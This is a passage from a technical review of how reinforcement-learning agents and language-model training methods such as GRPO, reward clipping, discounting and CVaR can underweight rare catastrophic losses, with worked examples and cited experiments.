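Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested forgetting more directly in *Trial without Error* (2017). They made the bottom of the screen off limits in the video game Pong. For about four hours, a person watched an agent learn the game and blocked every move into the forbidden zone. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty whenever it attempted a forbidden move. Because the classifier stopped every attempt, the researchers could count attempts without any disasters.

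The attempts never stopped. To find out why, the researchers switched off learning in some runs. In some runs, they also made the agent always choose its top-rated move instead of picking moves at random in proportion to their ratings.

| How the agent chose moves | Forbidden attempts per game, learning on | Forbidden attempts per game, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
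| Always the top-rated move | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice cannot be the main cause, since removing it while learning continued made the attempts more frequent. Switching off learning reduced them in both cases. After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a forbidden move still swung between one in a billion and 30%. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting the penalty and had to repeat the mistake occasionally to relearn it. The table shows that continued learning caused most of the attempts, but the reason could instead be noisy updates, which would also make a settled policy drift.

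In a comparison without blocking, another agent's penalty for entering the zone was larger than anything it could gain in a game. Its disasters became rare but did not stop. The agent had experienced both the disaster and a sufficient penalty, so neither ignorance of the danger nor a weak penalty explains these failures.

Having a person block disasters works only while they are fairly common. The Pong classifier needed 120 examples of forbidden moves. The untrained agent attempted one in every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting the examples took about four hours. A trained agent attempted one in about 100,000, and at that rate collecting them would take 110 days.

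A simpler defense against forgetting is to record the mistakes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a method that lists every action that led to disaster, along with the situation in which it was taken, and forbids the agent to repeat that action in that situation. Several agents can share one list, so each learns from the others' disasters. In a toy environment, agents with the list earned more and made fewer catastrophic mistakes than those without it. The method can't prevent the first disaster. It also assumes that exact situations recur and that someone can tell the agent which action was to blame, which is hard when the fatal choice came many moves before the disaster.

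These experiments used small networks and simple games. They show that an agent can forget a disaster it once avoided, but not how often larger, more recent systems do so.

### Rare cases in language-model training

Language models can miss rare cases for a similar reason. A common way to train a model on mathematics is to have it attempt a problem several times, check which answers are right, and make the better attempts more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training program compares each attempt with the average of its group. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

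Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, ask how often a group changes the model without containing a particular rare kind of correct solution. If the model solves the problem with probability m, and finds the rare solution with probability t, the chance for a group of N attempts is

(1 − t)ᴺ − (m − t)ᴺ − (1 − m)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is absent. The other two subtract the groups in which the attempts are all right or all wrong. The second column in the table below applies the formula to a problem that the model solves half the time, and by the rare method 5% of the time. The other columns give the researchers' results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

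| Attempts per group | Chance of learning without the rare method | Problems solved in one try | Problems solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 71% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 66% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 44% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Groups of two sampled solutions often leave the model unchanged, so they do little to make its rare solutions less likely. Large groups usually include the rare solution. Medium-sized groups are the worst because they often update the model without including the rare solution, which shifts probability toward the solutions that were sampled. Before this training, the model solved 10.9% of problems in one try and 70.5% within 256 tries. Training in groups of eight made it more reliable but narrower.

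Plyusov and colleagues reduced the weight of groups in which most attempts succeeded. With groups of eight, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, and the share solved in one attempt from 37.3% to 38.6%.

Their experiments concern rare successes and don't establish whether rare losses behave the same way, but the sampling arithmetic applies to both. If a tactic ends in disaster once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts that all use it will contain no disaster 99.2% of the time. The model would therefore receive a training signal about the disaster only occasionally, and the strength of that signal would depend on how the training method scales and limits extreme rewards.

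### Failures that ordinary tests miss

Tests of a trained agent can also miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid body to stand without falling. After 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000. A test of another 300,000 runs would have had a 7% chance of finding no falls, and most tests are much shorter. The agent may still have fallen because it had so few falls to learn from, since 300,000 runs at that rate contain fewer than three on average.

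To find failures more efficiently, the researchers trained a network to predict which starting positions were dangerous, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen much more often. They then drew many starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. This typically took 33 runs, while random testing took about 3,100 times as many. In a driving simulator, the search typically took 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

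The method relies on the finished agent failing in the same kinds of situation as its weaker predecessors. Replaying the starts that had caused falls in training was less reliable. For one of the humanoid agents, replaying them revealed no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those starts but could still fall from others.

It is also hard to choose between agents when tests miss their failures. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different stages of training. After 500,000 random test runs, 36 versions had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36. The guided method selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

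A search that concentrates on dangerous cases will make an agent look worse than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this by counting each result in proportion to how much more or less often it would occur in reality. In the opening example, a tester with a simulator could make the loss of 2,000 occur in half of the tries. Each loss then counts for 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of its size, and each payment of 1 counts for 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. The average is

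0.5 × (−2,000 × 0.002) + 0.5 × (1 × 1.998) = −1.001.

The answer is the same as before, but now nearly every tester gets close to it. After 500 ordinary tries, the estimate has a standard error of 2.8, which is larger than the value being estimated. With importance sampling, the standard error is 0.13. Ordinary sampling would need about 220,000 tries to match that.

Real tasks are harder because the tester does not know in advance what leads to disaster. Corso and colleagues explain that the ideal test would sample only failures, each in proportion to its likelihood, and that a poor choice of what to sample can make the estimate very erratic. A search that converges on one kind of failure may also miss the others. Uesato and colleagues used their risk predictor to choose what to sample, and could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 15,000 runs instead of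 510,000.

While that method changes only how each run starts, *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes one that changes what happens at every step. In a small grid world with a moving patch of lava, a program learned to steer the lava toward situations that made the agent fail, then corrected the estimated failure rate for this steering. The estimate converged on the true rate of about 0.4% after 552 runs on average, while ordinary testing took 19,306. The tester must control the environment's random events and know their real odds, which is usually possible only in a simulator.

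### The limits of learning by exploring

An agent in the real world may have no simulator that includes the relevant danger and no chance to start over. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that asymptotic optimality, a common goal in learning theory, is then fatal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a modest demand, since an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by making the best of the trap.

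The proof supposes that such an agent tries some course of action a certain number of times and then stops. In one possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. To do well in that environment too, the agent must try again, and the same reasoning applies after every further try. It therefore keeps trying everything, without end. If one of the things it tries has even a small fixed chance of destroying it each time, its chance of survival falls toward zero, as it does for the delivery robot that keeps driving through the crowd.

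The theorem therefore implies that the agent will, with probability one, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. For a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most of its other abilities too, so Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitation. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

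An agent can escape this result by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of ½. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after that, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to the date never coming. Trying the second action at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.50 for always playing safe. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so it stops for good. If the rewards begin later, it will never find out. As with the hot stove, the agent may be wrong forever, but here it has correctly judged that finding out would mean giving up too much expected reward.

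One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and accepted that he might be missing something.

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn a lot from exploring, it lets the mentor choose the action. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and consults the mentor less and less. The approach is safe only if the mentor does not explore recklessly.

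Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that tries to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never sees how risky its actions were and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. They first prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty.

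The analysis then adds two assumptions. The mentor's advice in one situation must be nearly as good in similar situations, and the mentor's policy must belong to a family simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Under these conditions, an agent can ask for help whenever a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. As the run gets longer, its total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks.

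Avoiding catastrophe is easier than avoiding it while also earning reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must do both in a world with irreversible mistakes and no resets. In its example, an agent chooses between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learner can guarantee a good outcome by trying them, but a mentor who knows the difference can identify the better action with one answer.

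The guarantee may require very long runs to be useful. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over a run of length T grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step therefore takes a run 16 times as long with one number, and about 4 million times as long with ten. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent may learn much faster in practice. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent with an overcautious mentor can meet it while remaining overcautious.

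## How rewards and training objectives treat large losses

An agent can crash thousands of times in training and still give crashes too little weight, because training programs often clip, discount, simplify or rescale the rewards it learns from. Any of these steps can make a disaster count for less than it should, and some can also exaggerate small losses.

### Clipping

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an early success of neural networks in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same kind of network on seven Atari games with very different scoring. They changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that they could use one learning rate for all the games. They warned that this could hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

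The cost is easy to calculate for the action that pays 1 point but loses 2,000 once in 1,000 tries. Its expected value is −1.001. After clipping, it becomes

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1 = +0.998.

More experience does not help, because every loss counts as 1 point. The agent would be just as likely to take the action if the loss were 2 million points.

Clipping can also make an agent too cautious. In the Atari game Pitfall, penalties can be as small as 1 point, while positive rewards run from 2,000 to 5,000. A move with a 75% chance of losing 1 point and a 25% chance of gaining 2,000 is worth about 499 points on average, but −0.5 after clipping. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that clipping made learning Pitfall nearly impossible. Multiplying all rewards by 0.001 instead kept their relative sizes, and learning succeeded.

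Atari researchers have since found alternatives to clipping. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, which trains on unclipped rewards and continually rescales the values the network learns. Several later agents compress large values instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Compression preserves the difference between large and small losses but can still underweight the large ones. If an agent averaged the square roots of its gains and losses, keeping their signs, it would rate the same action at 0.999 − 0.001 × √2,000, or about +0.95.

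### Discounting

Most reinforcement learners count later rewards for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward shrinks by 1% for every step of delay, so a loss of 10,000 that lies 500 steps ahead counts as

10,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 66.

Suppose the agent can earn 1 point a step for the 500 steps before that loss arrives. Those points have a discounted value of about 99, which is more than the discounted loss, so the agent accepts the deal even though it loses 9,500 points overall.

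Discounting also shrinks the earnings that an agent forfeits when it is destroyed. The delivery robot should take the safe route on a long contract. If the contract never ends and the robot discounts its points by time step, the better route depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor per step | A loss of 10,000, 500 steps ahead, counts as | Value of always taking the short route | Value of always taking the safe route |
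|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 66 | 770 | 359 |
| 0.999 | 6,064 | 4,443 | 3,958 |
| 0.9999 | 9,512 | 8,100 | 39,958 |

At 0.99, the robot drives through the crowd on every trip, even with full knowledge of the 1% risk and a perfect plan.

Discounting at 0.99 is correct if each time step carries a 1% chance that the contract ends for some unrelated reason, because the two have the same effect, but it is a mistake if the trainers picked 0.99 only to make learning easier. In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues list the link between discounting and long-run growth in reinforcement learning as an open question.

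### Pass-or-fail rewards

Developers often train language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The most popular reward for this training is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, as described in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025).

If a model's reward is 1 for success and 0 for any failure, a harmless failure and a ruinous one score the same. Suppose the model has to repair a company's database. One method works 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the database as it was. Another works 96% of the time and otherwise erases it. The second method earns the higher average reward, 0.96 against 0.95. Subtracting a penalty of more than 0.25 whenever the database is erased would give the first method the higher average.

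This kind of training usually doesn't use discounting. GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of its group, gives every word of an answer the same credit or blame, regardless of its position.

### Normalizing within a group

Other tasks have graded rewards, with larger penalties for worse outcomes. GRPO can also remove most of the difference between these penalties. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the attempt's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

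Take a group of G rollouts in which one ends in a loss of L and the others score 0. The average is −L/G. The disaster is L(G − 1)/G below the average, and each of the others is L/G above it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance:

√( [ (L(G − 1)/G)² + (G − 1)(L/G)² ] / G ) = L√(G − 1)/G.

Dividing the disaster's distance by this gives its advantage:

−[L(G − 1)/G] / [L√(G − 1)/G] = −√(G − 1).

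When advantages are computed by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, the size of a single large loss cancels out. In a group of eight where the other seven rewards are equal, the large loss gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it is 10 points or 10 million.

No other set of rewards can exceed this limit. Distances from an average add up to zero, so if one rollout is d below the average, the other G − 1 are d above it in total. The standard deviation is smallest when they share that distance equally, and it is then d/√(G − 1). *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) states the limit as a theorem, and adds that an extreme reward also distorts the advantages of the rest of the group. Three groups of eight show how:

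| Rewards in the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of the harmless failure | Advantage of the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven successes (1), one harmless failure (0) | +0.38 | −2.65 | none in group |
| Seven successes (1), one disaster (−1,000) | +0.38 | none in group | −2.65 |
| Six successes (1), one harmless failure (0), one disaster (−1,000) | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In the first two groups, training discourages a harmless failure exactly as much as a disaster. In the third, it encourages the harmless failure almost exactly as much as a success.

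The limit can reverse which tactic training favors. Suppose half of each group uses an action that usually gains 1 but occasionally loses 2,000, and the other half does nothing and scores 0. In a group without a disaster, every use of the risky action has an advantage of +1. When a disaster occurs, its advantage can be no lower than −2.65. The risky action's average advantage is about +0.99, so training encourages it. Without the division, the average would be −0.5, and training would discourage it.

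The exact limit depends on the software. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives a limit of 2.47 for one failure among eight rollouts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two rollouts, normalization preserves only which one did better. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agent training that pools up to 200 individual steps, which raises the limit to about 14.

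Dividing by the standard deviation can also give a failure too much weight. If seven rollouts score 1 and the eighth scores 0.99, the eighth still has an advantage of −2.65. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that with pass-or-fail rewards and many rollouts, GRPO in effect maximizes

2 arcsin(√ρ),

where ρ is the chance of success on a problem. On this scale, an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. An agent whose only failures were disasters would therefore feel extra pressure to remove the last few.

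Some developers cancel that pressure by giving less weight to problems the model usually solves. One version that Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze multiplies each advantage by the group's failure rate, so a single failure among eight has an advantage of −0.33 instead of −2.65. This saves effort on easy mathematics problems, but it would also treat a task as easy if it nearly always goes well and occasionally ends in disaster.

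Trainers can avoid the limit by leaving out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division, not the subtraction of the average, as the step that changes what the model learns to maximize. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division made the trained model's answers better and more varied when the rewards were noisy scores from another model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

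Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, as *TRiMS* (2026) does to stop rare successes from causing erratic updates. If one rollout in a batch of 1,024 ended in disaster and all the others earned the same reward, the disaster's advantage would be about −28. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a route planner for self-driving cars, warns that dividing by each group's standard deviation can distort learning when reward sizes express priorities.

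### Training for the best of k attempts

People often ask a model for several solutions and keep one that works. Researchers measure this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, and some train models to maximize it directly. Failed attempts then do not lower the reward as long as one attempt succeeds.

Suppose one model solves the same 60% of problems every time, while another has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt, the first model solves twice as many on average. With eight attempts, the first still solves 60%, but the second solves about 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). Training for the best of eight would favor the second model, although a user who tries it once will usually get a wrong answer.

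With graded rewards, scoring only the best of k attempts can even favor a gamble that loses on average. Suppose a safe move always scores 5, while a gamble scores 10 with a probability of 30% and −10 otherwise. The gamble averages −4, but the best of eight gambles averages 8.8.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive how Pass@K training divides its effort. It multiplies the ordinary training signal on each problem by

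K(1 − ρ)ᴷ⁻¹.

The pass@K objective rewards a model when at least one of its K attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to p is K(1 − p)^(K−1). For K = 8, this is about 5.6 when the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 0.06 at 50%, and less than a millionth at 90%. Making a fairly reliable model very reliable therefore raises the reward very little. This is reasonable when someone can check the answers and discard the bad ones, but not when every attempt acts on a real system, because discarding a disastrous attempt does not undo it.

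These formulas are proved and hold for models of any size. The claim that they make today's large language models underweight the risk of ruin is only an inference. The experiments on group normalization measured outcomes such as answer quality, not whether the models take actions that risk disaster. Developers may also use rewards that penalize dangerous actions separately, or correct the problem in another stage of training.

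### An agent that learned to lose money

Small experiments can test the effect of a reward directly. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained an agent on a coin toss that adds 50% to the stake or takes 40% of it. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, with its usual settings. The agent started with 100 units and chose what share of its wealth to stake on each toss. Its reward was the change in its wealth.

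After 100,000 training runs, the researchers tested the agent in 100 games of 1,000 tosses. Its median final wealth was 0.00025 units. They then repeated the training with the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward, which makes the goal the fastest long-run growth.

| Reward during training | Median wealth after 1,000 tosses | Mean wealth after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
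| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The game and the learning algorithm stayed the same, so the reward caused the difference. The results varied between training runs, and the agent with the logarithmic reward sometimes learned to stake nothing, but the ranking was consistent. Neither remedy was perfect, since a player who always staked the Kelly fraction of 25% would have a median of about 49,800.

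The first agent was trained to maximize expected wealth, which is highest when a player stakes everything, so its losses alone do not show that it learned badly. But its median wealth of 0.00025 is far higher than staking everything would produce, and matches a constant stake of about 69%. The agent seems to have bet too much to maximize long-run growth and too little to maximize expected wealth. Baumann and colleagues think it learned to value risky bets from a few enormous wins in training. When they tested it in a million games, its mean wealth rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included more of these wins.

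The third row of the table uses a method called an *ergodicity transformation*. The program plays one game at full stake and records how the size of the gains and losses depends on current wealth. It then rescales wealth so that these changes are about the same size at every level of wealth. If the changes are proportional to wealth, the new scale is logarithmic, but the program does not need this as an input.

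A standard method for making agents risk-averse, which applies an exponential function to wealth, did worse. Agents trained with it never staked anything. This protected them from ruin, but they passed up a bet that even a cautious player should take in small amounts.

Baumann and colleagues also tried the learned transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. In Cart-Pole, where the run ends if the pole falls, the transformation helped slightly. In Reacher, where the agent guides a jointed arm to a target, they tested with a longer arm. The ordinary agent scored close to the minimum, while the agent with the transformation still succeeded. Each comparison used five runs.

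### Averaging growth instead of wealth

*Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) proposed a remedy that does not require a previously recorded game. Their agent maximizes a mixture of expected reward and long-run growth. When rewards multiply, the geometric mean of the growth factors measures that growth.

In the lunar lander task, where an agent must land a simulated spacecraft, every mixture tested beat the ordinary method, and in Cart-Pole most did. The 2026 tutorial reports that an agent trained only on the growth part also learned a winning strategy for the coin toss.

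It is less clear that the method handles ruin. The proof assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out absorbing states. The practical version also uses only a rough estimate of the geometric mean, taking the Nth root of the total reward over N steps and keeping the total's sign. With N = 5, the value used in Cart-Pole, a loss of 100 counts as 2.5 and a loss of 10,000 as only 6.3. The estimate can therefore shrink large losses much as compression does, even though the method is meant to protect the agent's long-run prospects.

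The tutorial describes a third approach that leaves the reward unchanged. The agent faces the same bet many times within each training run and learns from the final result. Over a long series of bets, enormous wins become so rare that training seldom includes one. The average result in training therefore resembles the typical one, and the agent learns to be careful. Baumann and colleagues caution that researchers have tested all three remedies only in fairly simple environments.

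### Training on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses bad outcomes directly. It is the average result in the worst given share of cases, such as the worst 5%. For the action that pays 1 and loses 2,000 once in 1,000 tries, the worst 5% consists of the 0.1% of disasters and another 4.9% of ordinary payments. The CVaR is

(0.001 × −2,000 + 0.049 × 1) / 0.05 ≈ −39.

An agent that maximizes CVaR will refuse this action. It will also refuse the version with a loss of 200, whose CVaR is about −3, even though it gains 0.8 points on average. Whether this is too cautious depends on what the agent should aim for.

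Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, showed how to train a policy for this goal:

1. Run the policy many times, say 100, and sort the runs by total reward.
2. Find the threshold for the worst 5%, which is the score of the fifth-worst run.
3. Ignore all the runs above the threshold.
4. Make the actions in the remaining runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run fell below the threshold.

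If the five worst scores are −40, −30, −20, −12 and −10, the CVaR is −22.4 and the threshold is −10. The runs get weights of −30, −20, −10, −2 and 0. Tamar and colleagues prove that repeating these steps leads to a policy that no small change can improve, provided that rewards vary continuously and some other technical conditions hold. They used the method to train an agent to play Tetris. The estimates become noisy when the share is very small, because few runs count.

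### Blindness to success

Ignoring the better runs has a serious side effect that Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call "blindness to success". They demonstrated it in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone that has a guard 20% of the time, and the guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32. Crossing the zone loses the agent 6.4 points on average, but in the worst 5% of crossings the guard takes about 76. The long path therefore has the better CVaR, even though the short path has the better average.

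The standard CVaR method learned neither. At one stage, about 90% of the agent's runs reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of those scored −32. The threshold for the worst 5% was also −32, so every run that counted was exactly at the threshold and had zero weight, and the policy stopped changing. In some batches, up to half of the runs took the long path successfully, but the method discarded them all because their scores were above the threshold.

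Greenberg and colleagues prove that luck will rarely rescue such an agent. If a share β of runs has the same lowest score, and the method uses the worst share α of N runs, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With 25% of runs tied, a 5% threshold and 400 runs per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than 1 in 10 million. Larger batches make escape even less likely.

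Their remedy starts training on all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so the agent first learns what success looks like. It also creates dangerous conditions more often than usual, here by making guards more common or more expensive. In the maze, the agent learned the long path when training combined both methods. With gradual narrowing alone it learned the short path, and with extra danger alone it got stuck.

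Training an agent to give disasters more weight can make it overly cautious and also less safe. Greenberg and colleagues tried to improve the worst 1% of results in a driving game. The standard CVaR agent stayed too far behind the car ahead, and even its worst cases were worse than an ordinary agent's. Their own method reduced losses in the worst 1% of cases by 28% compared with the other methods, and its car avoided the rare collisions that the ordinary agent had.

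Creating extra danger requires control over the environment, but the fix proposed in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) does not. A quantile is the score below which a given share of runs falls, and the CVaR at 5% is the average of all the quantiles from 0% to 5%. An agent can learn quantiles step by step from every run, including the successful ones. Luo and Delage add a training signal based on these quantiles to the usual one, which leaves the goal unchanged.

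In a similar maze, the standard CVaR method again failed. The new method learned to take the safe path, while another method that caps high scores did so in only some of its ten training runs. In a lunar lander task where landing on the right added a large random bonus or penalty, only the new method learned to land on the left nearly every time.

These tests involve frequent, symmetrical noise and focus on the worst 10% or 20% of results, so they provide little evidence about disasters that happen once in 1,000 runs. In the lander task, avoiding the noise also doesn't lower the average reward. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile part always converges to the best policy, though trainers can phase it out and finish with the standard method.

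### A risk measure for language models

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) apply a related risk measure to language-model training. They group questions into bundles of five and score each bundle by the number of correct answers. The worst 20% of bundles get extra weight, the middle 60% get normal weight, and the best 20% have no effect on the model.

The bundles avoid a problem like the one in the maze. If a model fails a single pass-or-fail question more than 20% of the time, its worst 20% of scores are all zeros, and giving them extra weight provides no differences in score to learn from. A bundle can score anything from 0 to 5, so its worst scores can still differ. Without bundling, the average score on two sets of easier mathematics problems fell from 68.3% to 65.8%.

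RiskPO aims to improve exploration, not safety, despite its name. Ren and colleagues want to stop models from settling too early on a few familiar ways of answering, which leaves hard problems unsolved. They prove that their objective preserves more variety than training on the average score, given an assumption about how the model's confidence relates to its results. They checked this assumption on one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

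RiskPO's gains were also measured on problem solving. On six sets of hard mathematics problems, a model of that size averaged 46.7% with RiskPO and 40.4% with GRPO. A risk-seeking version, which gave the extra weight to the best bundles, improved faster at first but stalled at 54% on one of the easier sets, while the risk-averse version reached 56%.

"Risk" here means the risk of getting hard questions wrong. A wrong answer scores 0 and training continues, so a bad bundle is unlike bankruptcy or a wrecked machine. A program that fails harmlessly and one that deletes its user's files would both count as one wrong answer. Ren and colleagues did not test whether their models became more careful with gambles or irreversible actions, and higher mathematics scores are not evidence that they did.

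## Search limits and blind spots in game-playing programs

Board games make it easier to separate poor reasoning from other causes of a bad decision. A chess or Go program is given the exact rules, and its only goal is to win. Researchers can often use a longer search or a stronger program to check whether a move was right. Losing is also a kind of ruin, since no later move can undo it.

### How averaging can hide a refutation

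Many strong programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of examining them all. The best-known version, UCT, repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves. A move's score is its average result so far plus a bonus, c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search favors replies that are bad for the program.
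2. On reaching a new position, estimate its value, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or with a neural network.
3. Add the result to the average of every move along the path.

The program then plays the move with the best average. Suppose it has two options, each allowing ten replies, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win:

| Move | Nine of the replies | The tenth reply | Average | Value against the best reply |
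|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Risky | +1 | −1 | +0.8 | −1 |

After one visit to each reply, the risky move looks better, although a competent opponent would refute it. UCT soon corrects this mistake because it returns to the tenth reply, which is best for the opponent. Three more visits to that reply lower the risky move's average to 0.38.

A longer refutation is harder to find. Suppose the opponent must find the one correct reply out of ten on several turns in a row, and any other reply lets the program win. If the search picks replies at random, the risky move averages +0.98 when the refutation takes two correct replies and +0.998 when it takes three, though its true value is −1 in both cases. Until the search finds the whole sequence, the first correct reply scores no better than the others, so the search doesn't try it more often.

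### Traps in chess

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) compares UCT with minimax, an older method that examines every line to a fixed depth and assumes both sides play their best moves. The paper defines a trap as a move that gives the opponent a short forced win. The trap's level is the length of that win, so minimax can detect a level-5 trap by looking six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. In 200 games between grandmasters, about 12% of the positions after 47 moves contained a trap of level 5 or less.

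The researchers let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to detect the trap. These are its estimates for four boards:

| Level of trap | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap | True value of the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −1 |

UCT would have avoided all four traps, but at levels 5 and 7 it rated a lost position almost as highly as its best move. When the search was then started inside the trap, with up to ten times the effort minimax needed, UCT recognized the level-3 trap. At levels 5 and 7 its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, though some runs found the level-7 win. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the winning line.

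Better evaluation of positions helped UCT, but not enough to make it strong at chess. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) replaced random play with the evaluation formula of an established chess program. Even with 50,000 rounds of search per move, UCT played only about as well as minimax looking two moves ahead. AlphaZero, which guides tree search with a neural network trained on its own games, later reached superhuman strength at chess, so traps do not prevent this kind of search from playing well.

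### Recovering from a misleading start

Because UCT averages all its results, early mistakes continue to affect its estimates. Ramanujan and colleagues show that if a move has averaged v over n visits, raising its average to t takes

n × (t − v) / (1 − t)

wins in a row. A move that averaged 0 over its first 1,000 visits needs about 2,300 straight wins to reach 0.7. In one set of artificial games, UCT took about 560 rounds to settle on the winning plan when its first samples pointed the right way, and about 3,800 when they pointed the wrong way.

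In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a much worse case, a one-player puzzle in which the player can stop or continue at each step. In a 20-step version, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, but continuing to the end gives 1. Until the search reaches the end, every result makes stopping earlier look better.

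UCT continues past a step only when the bonus for continuing makes up for a lower average. Continuing must therefore have had fewer tries than stopping, so each step needs at least twice as many visits as the next. With the bonus that Coquelin and Munos use, √(2 ln N / n), and a difference of at least 1/20 between the averages, it also follows that

N ≥ e^(n/800),

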